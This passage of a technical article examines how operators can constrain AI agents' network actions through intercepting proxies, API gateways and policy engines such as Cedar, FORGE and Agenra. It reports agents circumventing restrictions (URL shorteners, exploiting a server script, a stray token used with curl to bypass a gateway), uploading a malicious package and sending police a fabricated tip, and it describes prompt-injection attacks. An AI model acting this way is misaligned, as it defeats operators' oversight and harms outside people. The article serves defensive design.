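| Firefox's update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| A group of shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare, US traffic | 10.9% | 54% |

The last column varies partly because the shopping sites and Cloudflare also served old browsers, whose connections a proxy could improve. Between 10% and 40% of the intercepted connections offered encryption methods that attackers already knew how to break.

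Later test results for individual products were not much better. *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2020) examined 13 products that companies use to intercept traffic. Four did not check servers' certificates at all, so anyone able to redirect their traffic could have impersonated any website. Eleven accepted certificates signed with MD5, which researchers had exploited to forge a certificate authority in 2008. Three came with ready-made certificates instead of creating new ones for each customer, a mistake similar to Superfish's.

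These figures describe older products, and a new proxy for agents can avoid their faults. Codex's proxy uses rustls, a modern TLS library that does not include the broken encryption methods Durumeric and colleagues found. But a good library doesn't help if the proxy's developers turn off certificate checks, or if the operator turns them off to get rid of an error message. An operator can check that the proxy refuses bad certificates by having the agent connect through it to a server with an expired certificate and to one with a certificate for the wrong name.

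### Checking traffic without decrypting it

Cryptographers have looked for ways to enforce rules on encrypted traffic without giving the proxy access to all of it. *BlindBox* (2015), by Sherry, Lan and colleagues, describes a proxy that searches traffic it can't read for forbidden words. The sender breaks its message into short pieces, encrypts each one so that the proxy can check it for a match, and sends these along with the normal TLS traffic. The proxy compares the pieces with forbidden words encrypted the same way. A rule against "vol-93ab" would find the production deletion without revealing the token or the rest of the request. A limit on payments is harder to express, because it requires comparing numbers rather than matching words.

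The main delay comes from setting up a connection. The proxy has to get the words it searches for encrypted with the connection's key without learning the key, which took 97 seconds with 3,000 rules. Sherry and colleagues therefore recommend the method for long-lived connections. A bigger obstacle for agents is that the sender could encrypt harmless pieces for the proxy to check and send a different message through TLS. BlindBox relies on the receiver to detect this, so at least one side must be honest. An operator who doesn't trust the agent would have to persuade the cloud host to run BlindBox too.

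*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) avoids this and works with ordinary TLS 1.3 servers. The client sends its encrypted request together with a zero-knowledge proof that the ciphertext contains a request that follows the policy. The proof reveals nothing else about the request. It also has to show that the client used the key from the handshake, because some common encryption methods let a client construct ciphertext that decrypts to different messages under different keys. The proxy blocks any request that arrives without a proof, and a dishonest agent has no feasible way to produce a false one.

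Grubbs and colleagues tested this on name lookups sent over an encrypted connection. The proxy checked each proof in 2 to 5 milliseconds, but the client took several seconds to make one, and tens of seconds for some policies. Some versions also required the client to store hundreds of megabytes.

A follow-up system, *Zombie* (Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, 2024), does much of the computation in advance, while the client is idle. This reduced the delay for a name lookup to less than 300 milliseconds. It also supports rules that search for text patterns, like those companies use to detect leaked data. In another mode, the proxy forwards the traffic first and receives the proof later, which removes the delay. That may be acceptable for catching an employee who visits a forbidden site, but it would not prevent the deletion of the production volume.

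A company that runs its own agent usually has little reason to accept these drawbacks. The requests and tokens belong to the company, so it loses no privacy when its own proxy reads them. The drawbacks are easier to justify when one company runs the proxy for another company's agents, because the customer may want the rules enforced without revealing its data to the proxy's operator.

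## Why a readable request may still not reveal its effect

An intercepting proxy can read the text "DELETE /v1/volumes/vol-93ab", but nothing in that text mentions production data or customers. The effect of a request depends on three things:

effect = E(r, s, w)

The request is r, s is the state of the service when it processes the request, and w is everything that happens afterwards, including what other programs and people do as a result. The function E is the service's program plus whatever runs later. A proxy that intercepts TLS can read r, but not s or w, and usually not the service's program either.

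A proxy that examines only r is guaranteed to decide correctly only if the correct decision is the same for every s and w that might occur. If the company would permit E(r, s, w) but forbid E(r, s′, w), the proxy gets one of the two cases wrong. System-call rules have a similar problem because encryption makes different requests look alike. Here the requests are identical, byte for byte, so better decryption can't help. The proxy must either get more information about s and w or block every request that might have a forbidden effect, including many that would be harmless.

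### Safe methods

RFC 9110, the current standard for HTTP, calls GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE "safe" methods. A client that uses one asks only to read and does not expect to change anything on the server. Codex's read-only mode permits GET, HEAD and OPTIONS.

This definition covers only what the client asks for. The standard allows a server to do more, such as log the request or charge an advertiser for a click. It requires site owners to disable a destructive action, such as an address ending in "page?do=delete", when the request uses a safe method. But HTTP cannot enforce this rule, and some sites have ignored it. In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching a page's links before the user clicked them. Some web applications used ordinary links as delete buttons, so the program deleted people's data when they were only looking at a page.

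Some services use GET for major changes on purpose. The API for EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines and disks, accepts both GET and POST and reads the operation's name from a parameter called Action. A GET request with Action=DeleteVolume deletes a disk. Codex's read-only mode would let this request through if the agent had suitable credentials and EC2 was on the allowlist. Many websites also confirm a change or cancel a subscription when someone opens a link from an email, which sends a GET request.

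An agent can commit a violation just by reading data it has no right to access, even if the request changes nothing on the server. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.

An operator who knows a service well can replace "allow GET" with a list of paths that are actually read-only. The operator has to make a list for each service and recheck it when the service changes.

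### Many operations at one path

With GraphQL, the method and path are no guide at all. Suppose the cloud host offered a GraphQL interface. To list the volumes or to delete one, the agent would send POST /graphql with the same headers, and only the bodies would differ:

| List volumes | Delete the production volume |
|---|---|
| `{"query": "query { volumes { id } }"}` | `{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"vol-93ab\") }"}` |

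A proxy that only searches the body for "volumeDelete", the operation in the PocketOS request, is easy to evade. The outer format, JSON, lets the sender write any letter as a numeric code, so a server reads "\u0076olumeDelete" as the same word. A better proxy decodes the JSON and then parses the GraphQL inside it. It must also handle bodies that contain several operations, where a separate field selects the one to run.

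With a proper GraphQL parser, the operator can allow queries and block mutations, the operations meant for changing data. Like the rule about GET, this relies on a convention, which the service's developers can break by writing a query that changes data.

A proxy may parse a request correctly and still be unable to tell which operation it will run. To save bandwidth, some GraphQL services let a client register a long query once and afterwards send only its hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of the text. A proxy that did not record the registration finds a 64-character hash in place of the query and cannot identify the operation from it, because the query text is stored on the server.

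Other interfaces raise similar problems:

- **JSON-RPC**, a simple format for calling procedures on another machine, typically sends every call to one path and names the operation in the body. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, uses this format.
- **Microsoft Graph**, the API for Microsoft's office products, accepts up to 20 requests inside one POST, each with its own method and path. A proxy that reads only the outer request would find a single POST even if the body contained 20 deletions.
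- **gRPC**, which is common inside large companies, puts the operation's name in the path but usually sends the arguments as numbered fields in a binary format. The proxy can tell that a request deletes a volume, but it needs the service's definition file to know which field holds the identifier.

All of these problems can be solved with enough effort. Once the proxy has a correct parser and definition for each interface, it can identify the operation the agent is requesting and its arguments.

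### The state of the service

The two volume deletions differ only in an arbitrary identifier that the cloud host assigned. A proxy can permit one and block the other only if someone has configured it to treat vol-93ab as the production volume. If a developer later moves the live database to vol-7c1e, the same rule will let the agent delete that volume, and the deletion will look like a routine cleanup in the proxy's log.

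All seven sample requests depend on the state in some way. For each one, the table gives a situation in which the same bytes would have a different effect from the one its name suggests:

| Request | A state that changes its effect |
|---|---|
| List volumes | The company has almost used up its request quota, so the host rejects the next request from its monitoring system |
| Delete the staging volume | The live database has moved to this volume |
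| Delete the production volume | The company has moved to a new volume, and this one is an unused copy |
| Email a colleague | Ana is on leave, and her mail goes to an outside contractor |
| Email an outsider | The company has just bought Bob's firm |
| Pay $20 | This is the hundredth such payment today |
| Pay $2,000 | The account is in Japanese yen, so the payment is worth far less |

A request sometimes lacks the number that a rule needs to check. In *ceLLMate*, a paper on restricting agents that use a web browser, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule that lets an agent place Amazon orders only below $50. The request that places the order does not contain the total, which appears only on the checkout page. They also point out that a limit on each order's total would let the agent check out two carts at $49 each, so the rule has to count orders too.

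A proxy can look up some of the state. Before forwarding a deletion, it could fetch the volume's details from the cloud host and check for a "production" label. This works if the labels are accurate and the agent cannot edit them. An agent whose token also allows relabelling could mark the production volume as staging and then delete it, and each request would look acceptable on its own.

The state can also change between the lookup and the deletion, just as the data behind a system call's pointer can change after a check. A host could solve this by tagging each version of a volume's record and refusing any deletion that carries an old tag, but the proxy cannot add this feature.

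The destination of a web address can also depend on stored state. A URL shortener stores a long address and gives out a short one that redirects to it, so the short address does not reveal the destination. Anthropic found that Claude had used such services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. An egress proxy can usually still check the destination, because the shortener sends the long address back to the client, whose second request must also pass through the proxy. But if the agent gives the short address to a tool on another company's server, that server follows the redirect and the second request never reaches the proxy.

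### What happens after the request

A request may do little by itself but cause another system to act. When an agent pushes code to a repository, the push itself changes some files on a server. Many companies set up these servers to test and deploy every new version automatically. The deployment runs on another machine with the company's keys, so the new code might delete the production volume even though the agent never had a token for the cloud host.

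The proxy forwards the push as a compressed bundle of files. It could unpack the bundle and scan the code for suspicious commands, which would catch some accidents and careless attacks. But it cannot always work out what the code will do, because Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can correctly decide, for all possible code, whether that code will ever reach a particular step, such as a deletion.

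A request can also have a delayed effect if it uploads a cloud function, a small program that a cloud host runs on a schedule or when an event occurs. An agent could upload one that deletes vol-93ab at 3 a.m. the next day. By then the operator may have shut down the sandbox. The function runs in the host's data center, so its deletion request never passes through the company's proxy.

An agent can set up lasting effects in less obvious ways. One request can create a mailbox rule that forwards all future mail to an outsider. Another can add an SSH public key to an account, which gives whoever holds the matching private key access until somebody removes the public key. An operator can block these requests when the agent makes them, but only if they have thought of every operation that creates a function, a forwarding rule or a new way to access an account. Blocking code pushes too would make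 a coding agent much less useful.

A published software package takes effect on the machines of people who install it. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python software. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. A company that publishes Python packages must allow uploads to the same address in the same format. Removing a malicious package from the index stops new downloads but doesn't fix machines that already have it.

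### When the reply is lost

Even the party that sent a request may not know what it did. Suppose the agent pays a $20 bill and the connection breaks before a reply arrives. The client gets the same error in each of these cases:

| What happened | Payments so far | Payments if the client tries again |
|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | 0 | 1 |
| The service refused, and the refusal was lost | 0 | Probably 0 |
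| The service paid, and the confirmation was lost | 1 | 2 |

The proxy has no more information about the request's effect than the agent does, because it is the client in the connection to the payment service. Extra confirmation messages don't remove the uncertainty, since the last one can always go missing. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after two armies that must use messengers, whom the enemy may capture, to agree on a time to attack.

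RFC 9110 partly addresses this problem by defining some methods as idempotent, which means that sending the same request several times is intended to have the same effect as sending it once. DELETE is idempotent. If the agent repeats its request to delete the staging volume, there is nothing left to delete. POST, which the payment service uses, is not idempotent, and the standard forbids proxies from automatically repeating such requests. However, an agent can still read the error message and decide to pay again.

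A proxy that enforces a daily spending limit should count a payment with an unknown outcome as paid. It can also ask the service for a list of recent payments before it allows another attempt, although the list may not include a payment still in progress. Payment services can prevent duplicates by accepting a unique key with each payment and ignoring repeats, but only the provider can add this protection.

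### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, a Claude model used a public form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The request was simple, and its text was in plain English.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out as part of an automated test at Anthropic. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information about unsolved killings.

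Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description". It said the sighting was near a street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant. The page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m.

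Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny. The tip arguably broke none of the listed rules, yet Anthropic classes it as a sensitive form that Claude submitted "when it should not have". Fortune notes that the report also covers a second case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping just before submission.

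Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28, 72 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company alerted the police on October 7 and met them the next day. A note in Anthropic's own report gives October 8 as the date it shared the finding. The police then found the message in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets tips. The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said its safeguards did not make the fabrication less serious.

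Anthropic says Claude seems to have been producing example content for its task and not trying to mislead anyone, though the company adds that this view may change with further analysis. The explanation is plausible given the task, but the police still received a statement from an apparent witness.

An intercepting proxy could have read the whole request and found nothing wrong with its format or destination. A real witness might have sent the same words. The message was harmful because it was false, and detecting that would have required facts about a street in Philadelphia that appear in neither the request nor the website's database. Withholding credentials from the agent would not have helped either, because the form required none.

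The operator of a test knows that everything the test sends comes from a program, so any sighting it reports isn't real. A blunter proxy rule that let the model read random pages but blocked all form submissions would have stopped the tip, though it would also have limited the test to tasks that only involve reading. Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

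The delay also suggests that keeping a readable record is much easier than noticing what is in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases where models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic discovered the police tip 19 days after publishing this result. It considers the tip much less severe than those incidents, so the tip doesn't contradict the result, but a search for break-ins could easily miss a polite message in a public form.

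The same kind of harm is possible with the sample requests. The company lets its agent email colleagues without approval. If the agent wrote to Ana that a supplier had changed its bank account, and Ana believed it, she might pay $2,000 to a stranger. The proxy would have blocked the agent from making that payment itself, but the email goes to an approved recipient, and the harm comes from what Ana does after reading it.

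### Maps from requests to named actions

A service's developers know what its requests do, so they could publish a list of requests and their effects for proxies to use. Meng and colleagues propose this for agents that operate websites through a browser. Such an agent clicks and types, but a rule about clicks would be useless because the same point on the screen may open an email on one page and delete it on another. Any change the agent makes on a website requires a request to the site's server, and that request has a more stable meaning than a click.

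Their system, ceLLMate, is an extension for the Chrome browser. It checks requests inside the browser, so it doesn't need to intercept TLS. The process has three steps:

1. The website publishes an "agent sitemap", which matches each kind of request to a named action. In the example for Amazon, a POST to an address ending in "place-order" has the name PlaceOrder. An entry can also specify where to find a value that is missing from the request, such as the order total on the checkout page.
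2. The website's developers or another trusted party write policies about the named actions. One policy allows the agent to view the cart, and another allows PlaceOrder if the total is no more than a chosen maximum.
3. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model picks the policies the task requires and fills in values such as a $50 limit. It receives only the task and the descriptions of the policies, so text on a malicious web page cannot influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and the extension then enforces it.

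Meng and colleagues tested the third step with 209 tasks on shopping, travel and software development sites. Each of three models chose exactly the right policies for more than 94% of the tasks in every category. Filling in values was harder. On 32 shopping tasks that required a value, the models got both the policies and the values right 26, 27 and 31 times. Some of the mistakes gave the agent more permissions than it needed, so the user's confirmation matters.

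The enforcement test of ceLLMate used a handwritten map for 51 operations of GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. The user's task was to comment on an issue or vote for it, so the policy allowed the agent only to read and write issues. ceLLMate blocked all 12 test scripts, which acted like an agent under an attacker's complete control and attempted attacks such as deleting a project, stealing an access token or adding the attacker's SSH key.

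The extension slowed browsing slightly. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a map of 100 entries, and 16.02 seconds with 300, increases of 7.25% and 15%. Language models usually take much longer than this added delay to choose each action, so users would hardly notice it.

If an entry in the map is wrong or missing, ceLLMate does not protect that action, and the agent may be able to do whatever the logged-in user can do. A website that adds a new way to delete projects therefore has to update its map at the same time. Values taken from the page can be out of date if the agent places an order before the displayed total has changed, so the prototype slows down rapid actions. The prototype does not cover WebSocket messages, which many sites use for live updates.

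A map also describes what the developers meant their program to do, and the program may contain mistakes. Bot Mutiny recounts another case from Anthropic's report, in which Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website. It found a script on the server that returned any requested file, and used it to copy the script's own code. That code contained a flaw that let it run commands on the server. A map might have listed the script as "GetFile", but it would have had no entry for running commands because nobody knew that was possible.

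Websites also have to write the maps. Meng and colleagues compare the work to writing API documentation and expect developers to do it to protect their users. They doubt that most websites will soon offer special interfaces for agents, because most sites took about two decades to adopt TLS. Their own proposal faces some of the same difficulty, although it requires less work because the website itself doesn't have to change. A company can also write maps for the few services its agents use, and volunteers might maintain public ones, as they do with the lists that ad blockers use.

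ceLLMate assumes that the agent can act only through web pages. An agent that runs its own code could send requests without the browser, so its operator would have to apply the map at an intercepting proxy instead. For the sample requests, such a map would name the operation, the volume, the recipient and the amount. The operator would still have to keep track of which volume is in production.

All 12 attacks on GitLab required an action the policy did not allow. The benchmark they came from also has scenarios on Reddit, where the attacker mostly wants the agent to post phishing messages or harass people. Meng and colleagues left these out because posting a comment is a legitimate action and only the content is harmful. ceLLMate does not evaluate the content of a comment it permits. A map for PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com could have named Claude's request "SubmitTip", but it would have given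 a real witness's tip the same name.

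## API gateways: replacing raw network access with named operations

An API gateway is a trusted component outside the agent's environment that offers the agent a short list of named operations, checks their arguments, and calls the remote service on the agent's behalf. To delete a volume, the agent sends the gateway the name delete_volume and an identifier. The gateway then writes the request to the service itself, so it doesn't have to work out what a request written by the agent means, as an intercepting proxy does. If the list has no operation for uploading a cloud function, the agent can't upload one through the gateway.

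A gateway's developers only have to get right the few requests their own code sends, whereas a proxy's rules have to be right for every request the server might accept, including those that use encoded letters, batches or hashes of stored queries. If an operation is missing from a gateway's list, the agent can't use it, but ceLLMate doesn't protect an action that is missing from its map.

Cloudflare documents a very small gateway for its sandboxes. Code in the sandbox can fetch http://my.kv/some-key, even though no such website exists. A handler outside the sandbox receives the request, looks up the key in one of the operator's databases and returns the value. The operator can add the handler for a setup script and remove it afterwards.

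Some products fall between a proxy and a gateway. *Claw Patrol* introduces a tool that the software company Deno built for agents that help run its production systems. Deno wanted to let an agent read a production database but never run DROP TABLE, the SQL command that deletes a table. Claw Patrol decrypts the agent's traffic, parses the SQL and applies rules about the command and the tables it names. The agent still writes its own SQL, so the parser must correctly interpret every statement the database would accept. A pure gateway would instead offer an operation such as get_customer(id), with the text of the query fixed in advance. That is easier to secure, but it limits the agent to queries that somebody anticipated.

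### One call, step by step

A gateway needs four operations to handle the seven sample requests: list_volumes(), delete_volume(volume), send_email(to, text) and pay(payee, amount). For example, the agent could call delete_volume with the staging volume, vol-7c1e.

1. **Types.** The gateway checks that the operation exists and that its one argument is "vol-" followed by four hexadecimal digits. The path trick "vol-7c1e/../vol-93ab" fails here. In the same way, the "to" argument of send_email must be exactly one address, so the agent can't slip in a second recipient after a comma.
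2. **Facts.** The gateway asks the cloud host for the volume's label. It doesn't accept a label from the agent, which might be mistaken or manipulated.
3. **Policy.** The gateway applies its rules to the operation, the arguments and the label.
4. **Request.** If the rules allow the call, trusted code builds the request "DELETE /v1/volumes/vol-7c1e" and adds the API token, which the agent never has.
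5. **Reply.** The gateway reads the host's answer and passes on only what the agent needs, such as "deleted". It drops headers and debugging text, which might contain the token or information about other systems.

### A policy for the sample requests

The company's policy fits in a few lines. In it, "spent" means the total payments the gateway has admitted in the last 24 hours. The gateway denies anything that no line allows.

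```
allow list_volumes()
allow delete_volume(v)      if label(v) = "staging"
allow send_email(to, text)  if domain(to) = "corp.example"
allow pay(payee, amount)    if 0 < amount ≤ 50
                            and spent + amount ≤ 200
```

At the start of a day, this policy allows the listing, the staging deletion, the email to a colleague and the $20 payment. It denies the production deletion, the email to an outsider and the $2,000 payment. The policy requires a positive amount because a payment of −$500, if the service accepted it, would reduce the total and allow more spending.

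Without the $200 limit, an agent could pay the $2,000 in 40 instalments of $50, each of which satisfies the limit per call. With it, the gateway allows four instalments and denies the other 36. The total also affects ordinary bills:

| Call | Spent before | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $50 | $0 | $50 | Allow |
| Pay $45 | $50 | $95 | Allow |
| Pay $50 | $95 | $145 | Allow |
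| Pay $50 | $145 | $195 | Allow |
| Pay $20 | $195 | $215 | Deny |
| Pay $5 | $195 | $200 | Allow |

Here the gateway denies a $20 payment that it would have allowed in the morning. A rule that keeps no record of earlier calls can't do this, because the two calls are identical.

The gateway has to add each payment to the total before it sends the request, not after the payment service confirms it. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example in which an agent with a $5,000 limit requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. If the rule counts only completed transfers, the total is still zero at each check, so all three go through and the agent spends $6,000. The rule denies the third transfer if it counts requests instead.

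### Amazon's AgentCore Policy

AgentCore is Amazon's service for running agents, and its gateway presents remote tools to them through the Model Context Protocol. Its policy feature became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Operators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for deciding who may do what. With shortened names, the limit per payment looks like this:

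```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 0 && context.input.amount <= 50 };
```

The gateway denies a call unless a "permit" rule applies, and a "forbid" rule overrides any number of permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, so a program can translate policies into mathematical formulas and analyze every possible request. AgentCore uses this to find rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, the comparison shows that a policy permits more after a developer adds a condition to an exception, even though the change looks stricter. The new version allows an order for 73 units of a limited-edition product that the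 old version denied.

The analysis can't check whether a consistent policy is the one the company wanted. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the policy below it tests for amounts under 500, so it would deny a refund of exactly $500.

Cedar keeps no state, so it can't express the $200 daily limit. AWS therefore released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. Each rule has a time window and can count matching events or add up one of their fields, so the limit becomes a "forbid" rule on the sum of payment requests. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis can't be used on a policy set containing these rules, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

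The history covers only one session, and AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the caller chooses the session's ID. An agent that can set its own ID could therefore spend $200, start a new session and spend another $200. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* says that such a limit "is not a security control against a determined caller". To make it one, the operator would need trusted code outside the agent's environment to set the ID. The limit also resets when an operator adds or changes one of these rules, because AgentCore closes the open sessions and the next session starts with an empty history.

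Classmethod's *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway* describes a separate rate limiter in AgentCore that can set limits per user. The limiter identifies users by a signed login token, so it doesn't rely on the session ID. It counts requests, connections and model tokens rather than dollars.

### FORGE: rules about what led to an action

Some policies depend on where a request came from as well as on a running total. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that records an agent's messages, tool calls and results as a graph. An arrow connects each event to any later event it may have influenced. Before each action, FORGE evaluates a policy written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases.

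In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarize a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker. The agent obeys, reads a confidential file and tries to email it out. In plain notation, the policy that stops this is:

```
tainted(x)  if x is untrusted input
tainted(x)  if x depends on y and tainted(y)
secret(x)   if x is sensitive input
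secret(x)   if x depends on y and secret(y)
deny(a)     if a sends data outside
               and tainted(a) and secret(a)
```

The supplier's document is untrusted and the internal file is sensitive. The email depends on both, so it gets both labels and FORGE blocks it. If the agent had read only the supplier's document, the email would be tainted but not secret, and this rule would not block it. The second and fourth lines are recursive, so the labels can pass along a chain of any length, including through several agents.

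FORGE cannot determine which part of a conversation influenced a model's next message, so it treats all of it as an influence. This can block too much, but omitting a real influence would be more dangerous because the policy would not account for that part of the history.

If the rules derive a denial, the action never runs, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the recorded facts are accurate. Because the rules are written in Datalog, evaluating them on a finite set of facts always finishes and gives a single result. The rest of the argument depends on FORGE's design, and Palumbo and colleagues include FORGE's own code among the things the operator must trust.

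In five trials of the email attack, an agent whose prompt told it not to leak data leaked it every time without FORGE and never with it. In a system where several agents look up drug information, the agents made 40 unauthorized database queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, and they answered correctly in all 15 trials either way. On a customer-service benchmark, three models completed an average of 81.5% of airline tasks with FORGE and 74.7% without it, probably because FORGE returns the reason it blocked an action, so the agent can correct its mistake.

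The largest test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain an attacker's instructions. Palumbo and colleagues ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times in each configuration, using GPT-4o. In the configurations below, the agent also got a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Added defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
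|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the permitted tools for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, no important actions after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, checks on the origin of each action and its arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The figures for FORGE include some attempts that it blocked. If only attacks that took effect count, the last two rates fall to 0.3% and 0.2%, and the remaining attacks concern the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. However, even under the more permissive FORGE policy, the agent failed about a quarter of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete. The much simpler tool filter stopped most of the attacks and caused only about half as many of these failures.

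Gateway checks add little delay. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. Agents do lose time when they retry after a denial.

### Agenra: permissions that run out

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, study permissions that an agent uses up, such as the right to send one email. Their system checks each call with a core written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs about a program.

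An Agenra policy declares the effects of each tool and gives two lists of permissions, one from the user and one from the application. Every effect needs a permission on both lists, and each permission has a quota, one by default. In the paper's main example, an agent may send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The body must come from a tool called Sanitize, which selects the public fields. The policy leaves Alice's address blank, and only the result of the agent's call to a particular directory lookup can fill it. The core rejects a call that uses any other address, such as one suggested by an attacker's document. It deducts from the quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, so a lost reply can't lead to a second email.

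Lean verifies proofs about the functions that make these decisions at run time. One theorem states that if a rule requires an argument to come from a certain tool, every admitted call meets that requirement. Lean also checks selected parts of the claim that both lists cover every effect and no permission exceeds its quota, while a written proof establishes the whole claim.

The most original results concern changes to a policy, where even giving an agent more permission can break its work. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each. The core searches its permissions in order and uses the first that fits:

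| | First permission | Second permission | Delete A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | B, once | A, once | Both succeed |
| After | A or B, once | A, once | Deleting B fails |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission and leaves nothing for B. The agent can also now delete A twice. Without advance knowledge of the agent's requests, no method of choosing which permission to use up can always avoid such failures. For example, if one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, the core must use up one of them when the agent deletes A, and the agent's next request may need that same permission.

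Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check each change for two separate properties. A change preserves existing work if

admitted(old policy) ⊆ admitted(new policy),

where each side is the set of call sequences that the policy admits. It is safe if the new policy still excludes every forbidden effect. Raising the report's email quota from one to two preserves all existing work but lets the agent send a second email, which the task forbids.

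For the first property, Lean checks a proof that every payment under the old permissions has a counterpart under the new ones. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 policy changes they wrote themselves. The check certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that did not. The checks took about a tenth of a second. The researchers also built a search for forbidden call sequences, which scales much worse. In the report example, covering all sequences of up to six events took 0.8 seconds, and covering those of up to eight took 154 seconds.

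Trials with live agents were less informative about Agenra's advantages. Without a guard, a Qwen model under attack sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs, and a Hermes model sent it in one of 20. Neither model sent it with Agenra, but a simple hand-written guard did equally well. The attacks still disrupted the work, and Qwen completed only five of its 20 tasks with or without a guard.

Neither research system handles the $200 limit as directly as Dogwood. Datalog, as FORGE uses it, has no built-in notion of time, so the policy author would have to manage timestamps by hand. Agenra's quotas count effects, not dollars, and don't reset after a day. An operator could allow four payments of at most $50 per task. That would cap the task's total at $200, but the core would then refuse a fifth $20 payment after only $80 of spending.

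### Tools that do more than they declare

All these guarantees concern declared operations. The policy for delete_volume is reliable only if the operation deletes one volume and does nothing else. Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool that deletes several items at once, but they declared fewer deletions than it performed, and the verified core let an undeclared deletion through. The proofs were still correct, because they assume the declarations are accurate.

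A real service can cause the same problem without anyone lying. When PocketOS lost its volume, the backups seemed to disappear with it, and a developer who declared the operation as "delete one volume" would have left out the backups. A tool called run_tests is worse because it runs code the agent wrote. If that code can reach the network, the tool's effects include anything the network allows.

### A shell and a stray token

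The other assumption is that no call avoids the gateway. Suppose the company installs a gateway with the policy above, but the agent also has a shell on a machine with ordinary internet access. The agent calls delete_volume for vol-93ab, and the gateway denies it. The agent then searches the disk, finds an old token in a configuration file, and uses curl to send the deletion request straight to api.cloud.example. The host deletes the volume, and the gateway's log contains only the earlier denial.

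PocketOS's agent had a shell, a route to Railway and a token from an unrelated file, so a gateway alone would not have saved the data. AWS states that AgentCore's policies apply to tool traffic that goes through its gateway, so other traffic is not covered. FORGE attaches its checks to the functions that agent software uses to call tools and to two common Python libraries for web requests. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that code writing directly to a socket bypasses these checks, just as it bypasses probes on a TLS library. *Security Firewall for Agents* (Dahl, 2026) explains that Claw Patrol was built as an external firewall because programs started by an agent can evade controls on the agent's tools.

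To act behind the gateway's back on a service that requires a login, an agent needs both a route and a credential. The operator can remove either one, but the strong guarantee needs both measures:

| | Agent has a direct route to the internet | Agent can reach only the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent can read tokens** | It can delete the production volume with curl | It can't use a token directly but might leak one in an email |
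| **Only the gateway has tokens** | It can use a stray token or a service that needs no login | Every deletion it requests goes through the policy |

The bottom right cell combines credential brokering with an outer firewall that blocks egress. The gateway must also ignore any credentials the agent supplies. A token left in an old file is then useless to the agent, because the agent can reach only the gateway, which ignores the token.

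### Credential brokering

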